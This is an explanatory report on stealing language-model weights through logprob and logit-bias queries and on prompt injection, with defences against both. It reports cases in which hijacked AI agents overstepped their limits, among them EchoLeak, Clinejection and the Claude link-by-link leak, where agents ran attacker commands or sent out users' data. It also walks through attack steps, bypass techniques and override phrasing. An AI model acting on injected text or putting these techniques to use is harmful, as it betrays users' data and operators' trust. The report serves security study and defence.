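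Carlini and colleagues' own method uses the boundary between labels. The attacker finds an input at which "dog" turns into "car" and then moves along the boundary. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches on or off, which makes it bend, so each bend reveals a kink that the attacker could not see directly. They recovered all 935,370 weights and constants of an image classifier this way on an ordinary server with GPU support. The older method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps on the same network.

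They conceded that they would miss a neuron that didn't help shape the boundary, but thought this unlikely in a normally trained network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) presents the problem as more serious, because neurons that are almost always active produce few bends and can block the attack as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, but its test cases were still fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

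### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output end instead. The team, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, targeted the models that OpenAI and Google were selling at the time.

A typical language model ends with a plain matrix multiplication. Everything before it turns the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *g*(*p*). The model multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, the projection layer, to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

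*z* = *W* *g*(*p*)

*W* has one row per token and *h* columns, and the vocabulary is usually far larger than *h*. Meta's first Llama models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. In the smallest, 4,096 numbers therefore determine all 32,000 logits.

In a toy model with four tokens and *h* = 2, the attacker sees the logits for three prompts but does not know the rows of *W* or the hidden vectors. The hidden vectors are (1, 2) for prompt A, (3, 1) for prompt B and (2, −1) for prompt C.

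| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each logit for C equals the corresponding logit for B minus the one for A. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B. Four logits could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the attacker concludes that *h* = 2.

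The columns for A and B also contain a disguised copy of *W*. Read across, they give token 1 the row (1, 3), token 2 the row (2, 1), token 3 the row (3, 4) and token 4 the row (0, 5). These are not the true rows, but they relate to one another in the same way. In both versions, token 3's row is the sum of the first two, and token 4's is twice the first minus the second. The attacker has recovered *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown, invertible 2 × 2 matrix. (Here its columns happen to be the hidden vectors for A and B.)

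More queries would not fully determine *G*, because *W* can be transformed and the earlier layers adjusted to compensate, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that this rules out exact recovery for common designs. Most real models rescale the hidden vector, so the earlier layers can compensate only for rotations and reflections. In theory, an attacker could therefore reduce the number of unknowns from *h*² to about *h*²/2, but the team had no efficient way to do this.

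#### Telling real dimensions from rounding errors

In a real service, rounding errors mean that prompt C would not be an exact mixture of A and B. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table of numbers into perpendicular directions and gives each one a "singular value", which measures how much the table varies in that direction. If *Q* is the table of logits, with a row per token and a column per prompt, the method writes it as

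*Q* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

Σ contains the singular values, which are large for real directions and tiny for rounding errors, so *h* is the number of values before the sharpest drop. The product *U* Σ, limited to those *h* directions, is the copy of *W* up to multiplication by an unknown matrix *G*.

The team first tried this on six models whose weights anyone can download. For five of them, its estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it reported 757 instead of 768. The team then looked inside that model and found that it uses only 757 independent directions at normal precision.

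#### Getting every logit from an interface that shows a few

No production service the team knew of returned complete logits. OpenAI's interface at the time returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but combining these with logit bias was enough to recover the complete logits.

Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the top two logprobs. For prompt A, token 3 is the most likely, and the attacker wants to compare token 4 with it. They add a bias of 10 to token 4, which lifts it into the top two. The service returns logprobs of about −0.001 for token 4 and −7.001 for token 3. Since gaps between logprobs equal gaps between logits, the attacker only has to subtract one from the other and take off the bias. If *y* is a returned logprob, *B* the bias, *i* the token of interest and *r* the reference token, then

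*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

This gives 7 − 10 = −3, which is correct because token 4's logit is 3 below token 3's. Repeating the calculation for the other tokens gives −2, −1, 0 and −3 for prompt A, each 3 less than the true logit. This shift doesn't matter because, if the attacker measures every prompt against token 3, prompt C's values still equal prompt B's minus prompt A's.

With five logprobs per reply, each query can compare four tokens with the reference, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To learn just the hidden size, *h*, the attacker can use only slightly more than *h* tokens and slightly more than *h* prompts. For *h* = 2,048, that takes a little over a million queries.

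The researchers also tested stricter interfaces, including ones that return no logprobs. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until that token displaces the usual answer, and the bias required equals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit and recovered about 18 bits of precision, compared with a quarter of a query per logit and 23 bits for the main attack.

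### What the 2024 attacks recovered

OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five of its models and then confirmed every hidden size the team had found. The team extracted the whole projection layer from two of the models, Ada and Babbage. For the other three, it only estimated what extracting the layer would cost, to protect the weights.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
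|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The widely quoted cost of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is for the Instruct version. The chat version would have cost about four times as much.

The team measured the error by choosing the *G* that best aligned the recovered layer with the real one, which OpenAI could check. After this alignment, the typical difference per weight was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage, while random starting weights were off by about 0.02 in the tests on downloadable models. The recovered layers were therefore close to the originals, apart from the unknown transformation.

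The group thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, according to its 2024 blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. It had a working attack in November and warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both made it harder to use logprobs and logit bias in the same query, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it had nothing to fix. The team deleted the data it had collected and, at OpenAI's request, kept the GPT-3.5 sizes secret.

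#### A second group, and a different view of the leak

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed a hidden size of 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies would raise the measured figure. OpenAI has kept the true number private, so outsiders cannot check this guess against the other team's result. The further inference that the model used around 7 billion weights at a time is weaker still, because it is based on other models with that hidden size.

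The two groups disagreed about whether a provider should want to prevent this. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, although they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning one layer. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because customers could use it to check on a provider. The set of directions in which a model's logits can vary is specific to that model. If the logits change but the directions stay the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the directions change too, it has probably retrained the whole model. A customer could also find out whether a company was selling someone else's openly available model under its own name. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) develops this idea. The rescaling step before the last layer places hidden vectors on a sphere, and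 *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipse that can serve as the model's signature.

#### How much of a model one layer is

Neither group claimed to have recovered most of a model. In the smallest Llama model, *W* has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million weights, which is 1.9% of the model's 7 billion. In the 65-billion-weight version, it has about 262 million, or 0.4%. The share tends to fall as models grow, because the other layers become larger and more numerous while there is still only one *W*. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 16,384 would have 0.16% of its weights in *W*.

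The attacker also does not know the *h*² numbers in *G*. That is 17 million unknowns for the smallest Llama, or 13% of the layer, and 67 million for the 65-billion-parameter version, or 26%.

### What providers can change, and what interfaces now expose

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. Carlini and colleagues were reluctant to recommend it outright, because developers use the option to control what a model writes. A list of banned tokens would serve some of the same purposes without leaking logits. A provider could also limit the number of biased queries per prompt, but it would have to track queries across all its customers to catch an attacker with several accounts. Adding random noise to the logits can hide the singular-value drop, but it also makes the logits somewhat less useful to honest users.

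A subtler option is to deceive the attacker by attaching extra columns to *W* and feeding them random numbers, scaled so that they barely affect the answers but look like real dimensions. The researchers used this method to make the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a hidden size of 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes disturbing the logits to conceal the hidden size, on the grounds that an attacker needs this number before trying to recover the layer itself.

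In practice, providers have mostly withdrawn access to logprobs. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares what different models return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 logprobs per position, and GPT-5 returned none. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five, but only in some configurations. Google allowed up to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped offering logprobs with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. No Claude model has provided them. The comparison ends in March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

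Recent papers differ on whether major providers still offer logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) states that they removed or restricted it in response to the 2024 attacks, while *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that major hosted interfaces still document it. Both can be true, since an interface may list an option that its newest models reject. Documented limits for logprobs are unreliable for the same reason. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all state a maximum of 20, but warned that the limit may not apply to some of DeepSeek's reasoning models.

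#### Newer attacks with less information

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the remaining options still leak information. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) examines interfaces that accept a bias but return only the chosen token. In exact arithmetic, such an interface can reveal the gaps between logits but not a constant added to all of them. But computers round the sums, and in ordinary 32-bit floating point the rounding step doubles at each power of two, such as 128. A bias that moves a logit past one of these points can therefore change which token is chosen, and that change reveals the logit's actual value.

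Chen and Gong recovered a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, assuming the attacker knows the type of arithmetic and a range that contains the logits. They tested the method on 11 downloadable models. In a separate experiment, they extracted the full output layer of a small model, up to an unknown invertible matrix, from token choices alone. Under certain conditions, a service can hide the constant shared by all the logits by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds any bias. This would not hide the gaps between logits, which were all that the 2024 attacks needed.

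*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* describes how to estimate a model's hidden size, depth and total number of weights without using logit bias. If the method works as claimed, the interface changes of 2024 no longer keep a model's dimensions secret. Knowing these dimensions is still much less than having any of the model's weights.

### Why nobody has recovered a whole production model

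No published attack has gone further than the 2024 one. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey covering 25 classes of attack on model services, still uses it as the example of exact extraction from a production language model. A successful attacker might not disclose the result, but each published method faces an obstacle that more queries do not remove.

The layer before *W* is the obstacle for an attacker working backward from the output. An attacker who has *W* × *G* can convert any prompt's logits back into a disguised hidden vector. For prompt C in the toy model, this gives (−1, 1), when the real vector is (2, −1). To recover more weights, the attacker would have to work out how the previous layer produced that vector, but they cannot see that layer's input, and the layer does more than multiply by a matrix. The 2024 method works only when matrix multiplication is the sole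 operation, and the team wrote in a blog post that even a single non-linear step would break it. The researchers answered "Probably not" when asked whether an extension could steal the entire model, though they did not rule out a new kind of attack.

The ReLU method starts from the input end, where the attacker knows what goes in. It requires changing an input by tiny amounts, but a customer of a language model can only swap one token for another. Most large models also use smoother functions than the ReLU, so they have no sharp kinks to find, and their replies carry too few digits to measure small changes in slope. They also contain components the ReLU method was not built to handle, such as attention, which combines information from different tokens in the prompt.

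Researchers have made progress on some of these components in isolation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers weights from one kind of block found in modern language models. The experimenters could feed any numbers into the block and read its output directly, whereas in a complete model other layers come before and after it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows mathematically how queries can reveal attention weights in a simplified setting, though its authors say the result has no immediate implications.

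Limited numerical precision is a barrier even for much smaller networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the existing query attacks for its own image models because the models use 16-bit arithmetic and have an unsuitable structure. It also describes newer work that measures electromagnetic signals to see which neurons are active, but this requires physical access to the hardware, which cloud customers lack.

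Attackers mainly lack a method for turning a model's answers into weights. The number of weights may be less of an obstacle than it seems. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, and 20 logprobs of 32 bits each could carry at most 640 bits per token. An attacker would therefore need the logprobs for at least 25 billion tokens. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba may have collected several times as many tokens, if replies averaged 1,000 tokens, but those replies contained no logprobs. A real attack would need far more than 25 billion tokens, because most logprobs would repeat much of what others had already revealed.

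A future attack might at least complete the last layer by exploiting how weights are stored. Providers often use only 4 or 8 bits per weight, so each weight can take only a limited set of values. Almost any wrong choice of *G* would produce weights that fall between those values, so in principle an attacker could identify the right one. Carlini and colleagues noted that this search is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works, but that particular cases may be easier.

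## What prompt injection is and how it does harm

Prompt injection takes much less skill than weight extraction. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. A few instructions in ordinary English, placed in the model's input, can make it do something its operator or user did not intend.

### How the attack got its name

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He asked it to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the joke phrase. It did so again after he added to his request a long warning that the passage might contain tricks.

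The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which compared it to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A careless website might build a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can then make the site delete its records. Developers were building products on GPT-3 in the same way, joining their own instructions to a stranger's text and sending the result as one string. The Economist, which Willison quotes on his blog, credits him and others with coining the term independently that summer.

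The attack was soon used against a public Twitter bot, which a recruitment startup released on September 15 to answer posts about remote work using GPT-3. Twitter users got the bot to reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work and to write as "we". They also got it to threaten to overthrow the president. In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) named these two kinds of attack. Prompt leaking makes the model disclose the operator's instructions, and goal hijacking makes it do a different task. The paper found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

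In all these cases the attacker typed the text into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that attackers no longer had to do this once applications began to fetch web pages and emails for the model. An attacker could put instructions where an application was likely to find them and wait for someone else to ask a question. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected its answers even when the text was invisible to the user.

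### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who wrote the text, whose instructions it overrides, and who is harmed if it works, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

| | Who writes the text | Whose instructions it overrides | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator's | Mainly the operator |
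| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's, and often the operator's | The user and the user's organisation |
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's rules on content | The provider's reputation, and anyone the content helps to hurt |

An employee who tricks the email assistant into revealing the firm's system prompt is using direct injection. If she gets it to write something the model's provider forbids, that is a jailbreak. If a supplier's email makes the assistant send her contracts to a stranger, that is indirect injection, and she is the victim rather than the attacker.

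Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect depends on who wrote the instructions, not on who entered them. Greshake and colleagues mention a website that adds hidden instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. This is indirect injection even though the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, because the website's owner wrote the instructions and the visitor may be harmed by them.

Other cases are harder to classify. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found they could make it swear at them. The customers were using direct injection if the swearing broke DPD's instructions, and were also jailbreaking the bot if it broke the content rules of the model's supplier.

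Some writers use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include jailbreaks. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), for instance, lists a famous ChatGPT jailbreak as an example. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objected to this broader use because developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to say something embarrassing tend to treat it as the model vendor's problem. They may then build an application that lets strangers read their customers' files.

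### Why the model cannot tell data from orders

The model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any fetched documents as one sequence of tokens, and the markers that separate them are also tokens. Training can only make a model more likely to follow text in a system message than text in a retrieved email. The same weights process the whole sequence, and no step in the computation checks whether the author of a sentence was authorized to give instructions.

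For example, suppose the email assistant has just read a message and can either start its summary or call the tool that sends mail. If the logits are 6 for the summary and 0 for the tool, the chance of a tool call is about 0.2%. A hostile paragraph in the email might raise the tool's logit to 5, and the chance to 27%. Better training might hold that logit down to 2, for a chance of 2%. The training would make the attack less likely to work, but the email could still influence the choice.

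A program can use a parameterised query to send a database the command and a visitor's text separately, so that the text cannot become part of the command. Willison hoped in 2022 that GPT-3 could have something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he thought this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the way current language models are built.

One version of GPT-3 accepted instructions and data in separate fields, but it was still vulnerable to instructions placed in the data field. Separate fields do not help much if the model receives their contents as one sequence. Punctuation is also a weak defense, because an attacker can imitate any boundary that consists only of text. Goodside tried a fixed template that put the passage to be translated inside quotation marks. Brian Mastenbrook got around it with a passage that seemed to close the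 quotation, supply a finished translation and begin a new request.

A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would not be very useful. If an employee asks an assistant to answer any urgent email, and a supplier writes "please confirm the delivery date by noon", the assistant has to treat that sentence as a reason to act. A request to send last year's contracts has the same form, and whether it is legitimate depends on facts about the sender that may not be in the email.

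### An attack on the email assistant, step by step

An attacker who wants the firm's contracts could proceed as follows.

1. **Hostile text arrives.** The attacker emails the employee a plausible question about an invoice. One paragraph is meant for the assistant and asks it to find recent contracts and send them to an outside address. The attacker may hide this paragraph from the employee, for example with white letters on a white background. The email carries no malicious program, so an ordinary virus scanner has nothing to detect.
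2. **The model reads it.** Later the employee asks for a summary of the day's messages from suppliers. The firm's application fetches them, including the attacker's, and adds them all to the model's input.
3. **The model uses the employee's permissions.** It generates a tool call to search the mailbox for contracts. The application runs the search with the employee's access rights. The attacker could not have searched that mailbox, but the employee can, and to the mail server this looks like a normal request from her account.
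4. **The data leaves.** The model generates a second tool call, and the application sends the contracts to the attacker's address. The model then writes the summary that the employee asked for. If the hostile paragraph also asked it to leave the attacker's email out, she might notice nothing until she looked in her sent mail.

Every tool has worked as designed, and the employee has not opened an attachment, clicked a link or revealed her password.

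In the last step, the attacker might have the assistant take an action instead of leaking data, such as deleting messages or sending customers new bank details in the employee's name. Greshake and colleagues listed many other possible goals. Hostile text could make a model recommend a scam website, leave facts out of a summary or stop giving useful answers. If the application keeps a memory between conversations, the instructions could be saved there and take effect again later. An assistant that reads and sends mail could spread a worm by copying the hostile paragraph into messages to other people, whose assistants would read it in turn.

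The attacker may not have to plan the details. When the researchers gave a model only a goal, it sometimes worked out how to persuade the user or what to search for. An attacker can also use a short first message to direct the model to a web page with longer instructions. If the model accepts images, the instructions can be inside a picture.

### What has to be in place for harm

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three things that together let an attacker steal data through a model: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. So did a connector for GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

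The firm could take away any one of the three.

If the assistant read only messages written by colleagues, an outsider's email would no longer reach the model directly. The attacker would need access to a colleague's account, or a colleague would have to forward the supplier's message or paste part of it into their own. But the employee specifically wanted help with suppliers' emails, so this restriction would remove most of the product's value for her.

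The firm could instead let the assistant see one email at a time, with no search tool and no access to files. A successful injection could then leak little beyond the employee's request, the system prompt and an email the attacker already had. It could still make the assistant send a fraudulent reply, because misusing a tool, unlike stealing data, requires only a route into the model's input and a tool worth misusing.

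Finally, the firm could remove the tool that sends mail and block every other route out. The model might still find the contracts and copy them into its answer, but the answer would stay on the employee's screen. Willison considers the route out the easiest of the three to remove without making the assistant much less useful. Most vendors have responded to reports of such attacks by closing the route that the data took. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests to keep data from leaving this way. OpenAI warns that hostile text can still reach the model in this mode and make its answers wrong.

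A firm that removes the sending tool may easily overlook other ways for data to leave. A web address can carry data, because whoever runs a website can see every address that visitors request from it. If the assistant's answer includes an image, the employee's software will normally fetch it from the address given, without the employee clicking on anything. An attacker who gets the model to include an image address that points to the attacker's website and contains a contract price can then read the price in the site's logs.

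Attackers can steal data even when an agent can send it only to approved destinations. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor examined Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work that could contact only certain websites by default, including Anthropic's own interface for developers. PromptArmor's hostile instructions included the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. In May researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening a message could leak data.

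### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's emails and any files the employee could open. The attack that the flaw allowed followed nearly the same steps as the one on the email assistant. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from Aim Labs' account.

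The attacker sent an email to someone at the target company. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the attacker worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. The email also asked that the reply not mention it. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot's search for relevant material retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model then put the most sensitive information it had into a web address in its answer.

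Copilot could not send email by itself, so the web address was the way out. Three obstacles remained:

- Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attackers used a less common notation.
- A link works only if someone clicks it. The attackers had Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's software fetched automatically.
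- The software refused to load images from websites that were not on an approved list. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list, and it would fetch any address it was given. The attackers sent their request through that service.

The employee might have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft began repairing the flaw in the spring and finished in May 2025. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on June 11, as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official record, lists the flaw as exploitable without user interaction, with no known exploitation. It also lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database.

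"No user interaction" and the popular label "zero-click" need some qualification. The employee did not have to open the email or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that would lead it to retrieve the attacker's message. That condition is easy to meet in a company where people use Copilot every day, but the attacker could not choose when to take the data.

Some descriptions of EchoLeak also overstate how new it was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from a production AI system. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and his list of such cases begins with ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim Labs made the narrower claim that it was the first zero-click vulnerability discovered in an AI product (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft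 365 Copilot*, 2025). Nobody has shown that anyone but researchers used it, but victims would have been unlikely to notice an attack, so the evidence that none took place comes mainly from Microsoft.

### A bug report that gave orders to a coding agent

Cline is an open-source AI tool for programmers, with more than five million installations. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report, known as an issue. On December 21, 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to each new issue. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could use this agent to take over Cline's releases.

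The application copied the title of each issue into the agent's instructions, and the agent was allowed to run commands. An attacker could therefore write a title that got the agent to install a software package of the attacker's choice. Packages can run code as they install, so the attacker's program would start before the model could inspect it. When Khan tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, it worked every time.

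The agent did not have the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with an automatic nightly job that did. By replacing files in that store, the attacker's program could make the nightly job run the attacker's code and hand over the credentials, which worked for the main releases as well as the nightly ones. No one at Cline had to approve or open anything, and after the first step the attack used well-known methods that did not involve AI.

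Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach Cline. He got no substantive reply and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped its release jobs from using the shared files and replaced its credentials. Two days later, it told Khan that the old credentials no longer worked.

This was wrong, because someone had deleted the wrong credential. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown person used the remaining one to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Its one addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. According to GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), OpenClaw is not malicious and no other files differed from the previous release. The release affected developers who installed or updated the program in the next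 eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline then released a clean version and revoked the right credential. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline also changed how it publishes releases. Its extensions for code editors, which had been the main concern, were not affected.

The intruder probably got the credential through prompt injection. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found, and so does the article that LWN quotes. Khan said it was unclear whether the intruder had used the issue-reading agent, though he called it the most obvious way in. He had seen failures in Cline's nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 that suggested someone had tampered with the shared files. According to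 a statement in the AI Incident Database, he did not cause these failures, because he had tested only on his own copy. Cline attributes the release to a compromised credential, which does not establish how the intruder got it.

The case is also hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. Whoever files an issue is in a sense a user of the agent that answers it, which would make this direct injection. Snyk calls it indirect, and the answers to the three questions mostly support that. An outsider wrote the issue, the agent was working for Cline's developers, and the injection harmed them and their customers.

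Programmers who use agents on their own computers face a similar danger from other people's code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent gave an attacker control of the programmer's machine by following a project's setup instructions, even though the project's files contained no malicious code.

### A leak of one letter at a time

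A third case, from July 2026, involved the tool that Claude uses to open web pages during a chat. Claude can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, so it already had access to private data. Anthropic had tried to prevent leaks by letting the tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, so Claude could not make up an address containing that data.

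Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, an exception Willison described on July 15. Paul built a website that posed as a security check and asked AI assistants to spell their user's name by opening one link for each letter. The tool allowed this because every link was a fixed address that Paul had prepared. His server recorded the order in which Claude opened the pages, which revealed the name. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen something else.

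The user only had to type the site's address into a chat or ask a question that led Claude to find it. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

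## Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Web developers know how to prevent SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. Providers instead use defences that reduce an attack's chance of success or the harm it can do.

### Commands, data and the next token

SQL injection relies on a program that joins a visitor's text to its own command. With a parameterised query, the program instead sends the command with a blank where that text belongs. The database determines which operations to run from the command and treats the visitor's text purely as a value. If a visitor to a site that looks up customers by name types an order to delete every record, the database only searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

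A language model can't separate commands from data the way a parameterised SQL query does, because both reach it as one sequence of tokens. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on December 8, 2025. Inside a model, he wrote, there is no "data" and no "instructions", "only ever 'next token'". He thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

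He suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce how often the trick works on a model and how much damage it does. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

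SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because databases had become a core part of many websites before developers protected them. He also feared a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their applications.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

One kind of defence changes the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict, ranking the operator's system prompt above the user and the user above a retrieved email.

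OpenAI's researchers tried this on GPT-3.5 with three levels of privilege and artificial examples of conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalises violations of more important rules more heavily.

This kind of training can make a model much less likely to obey a hostile email, but it can't guarantee that the model will refuse, because developers can't train on every possible attack. More examples may not help. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

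### Filtering out hostile text

A filter, or detector, is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It can also check what the main model is about to do. Providers like filters because they can add one without retraining the main model.

A list of banned phrases does little to stop prompt injection, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. A trained filter recognises more variations, but it can also block genuine messages. If the email assistant handles 200 genuine messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the employee loses two a day. A more lenient filter would block fewer genuine messages but let more attacks through. Some hostile text also looks like an ordinary business request, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, so it contains no suspicious wording for the filter to detect.

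Like training, a filter makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. Its error rate on past attacks may be a poor predictor of whether it will catch the next one, particularly if the attacker can test new wording against it.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how large that gap can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

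Many of those low figures came from fixed attacks, in which a defence's developers ran a set of hostile texts that had worked on earlier models and counted the successes. An adaptive attacker instead tries a text, sees how the system responds and revises the most promising versions. Nasr and colleagues automated this process with several search and training methods, and also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

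| Type of defence | Defence tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
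| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

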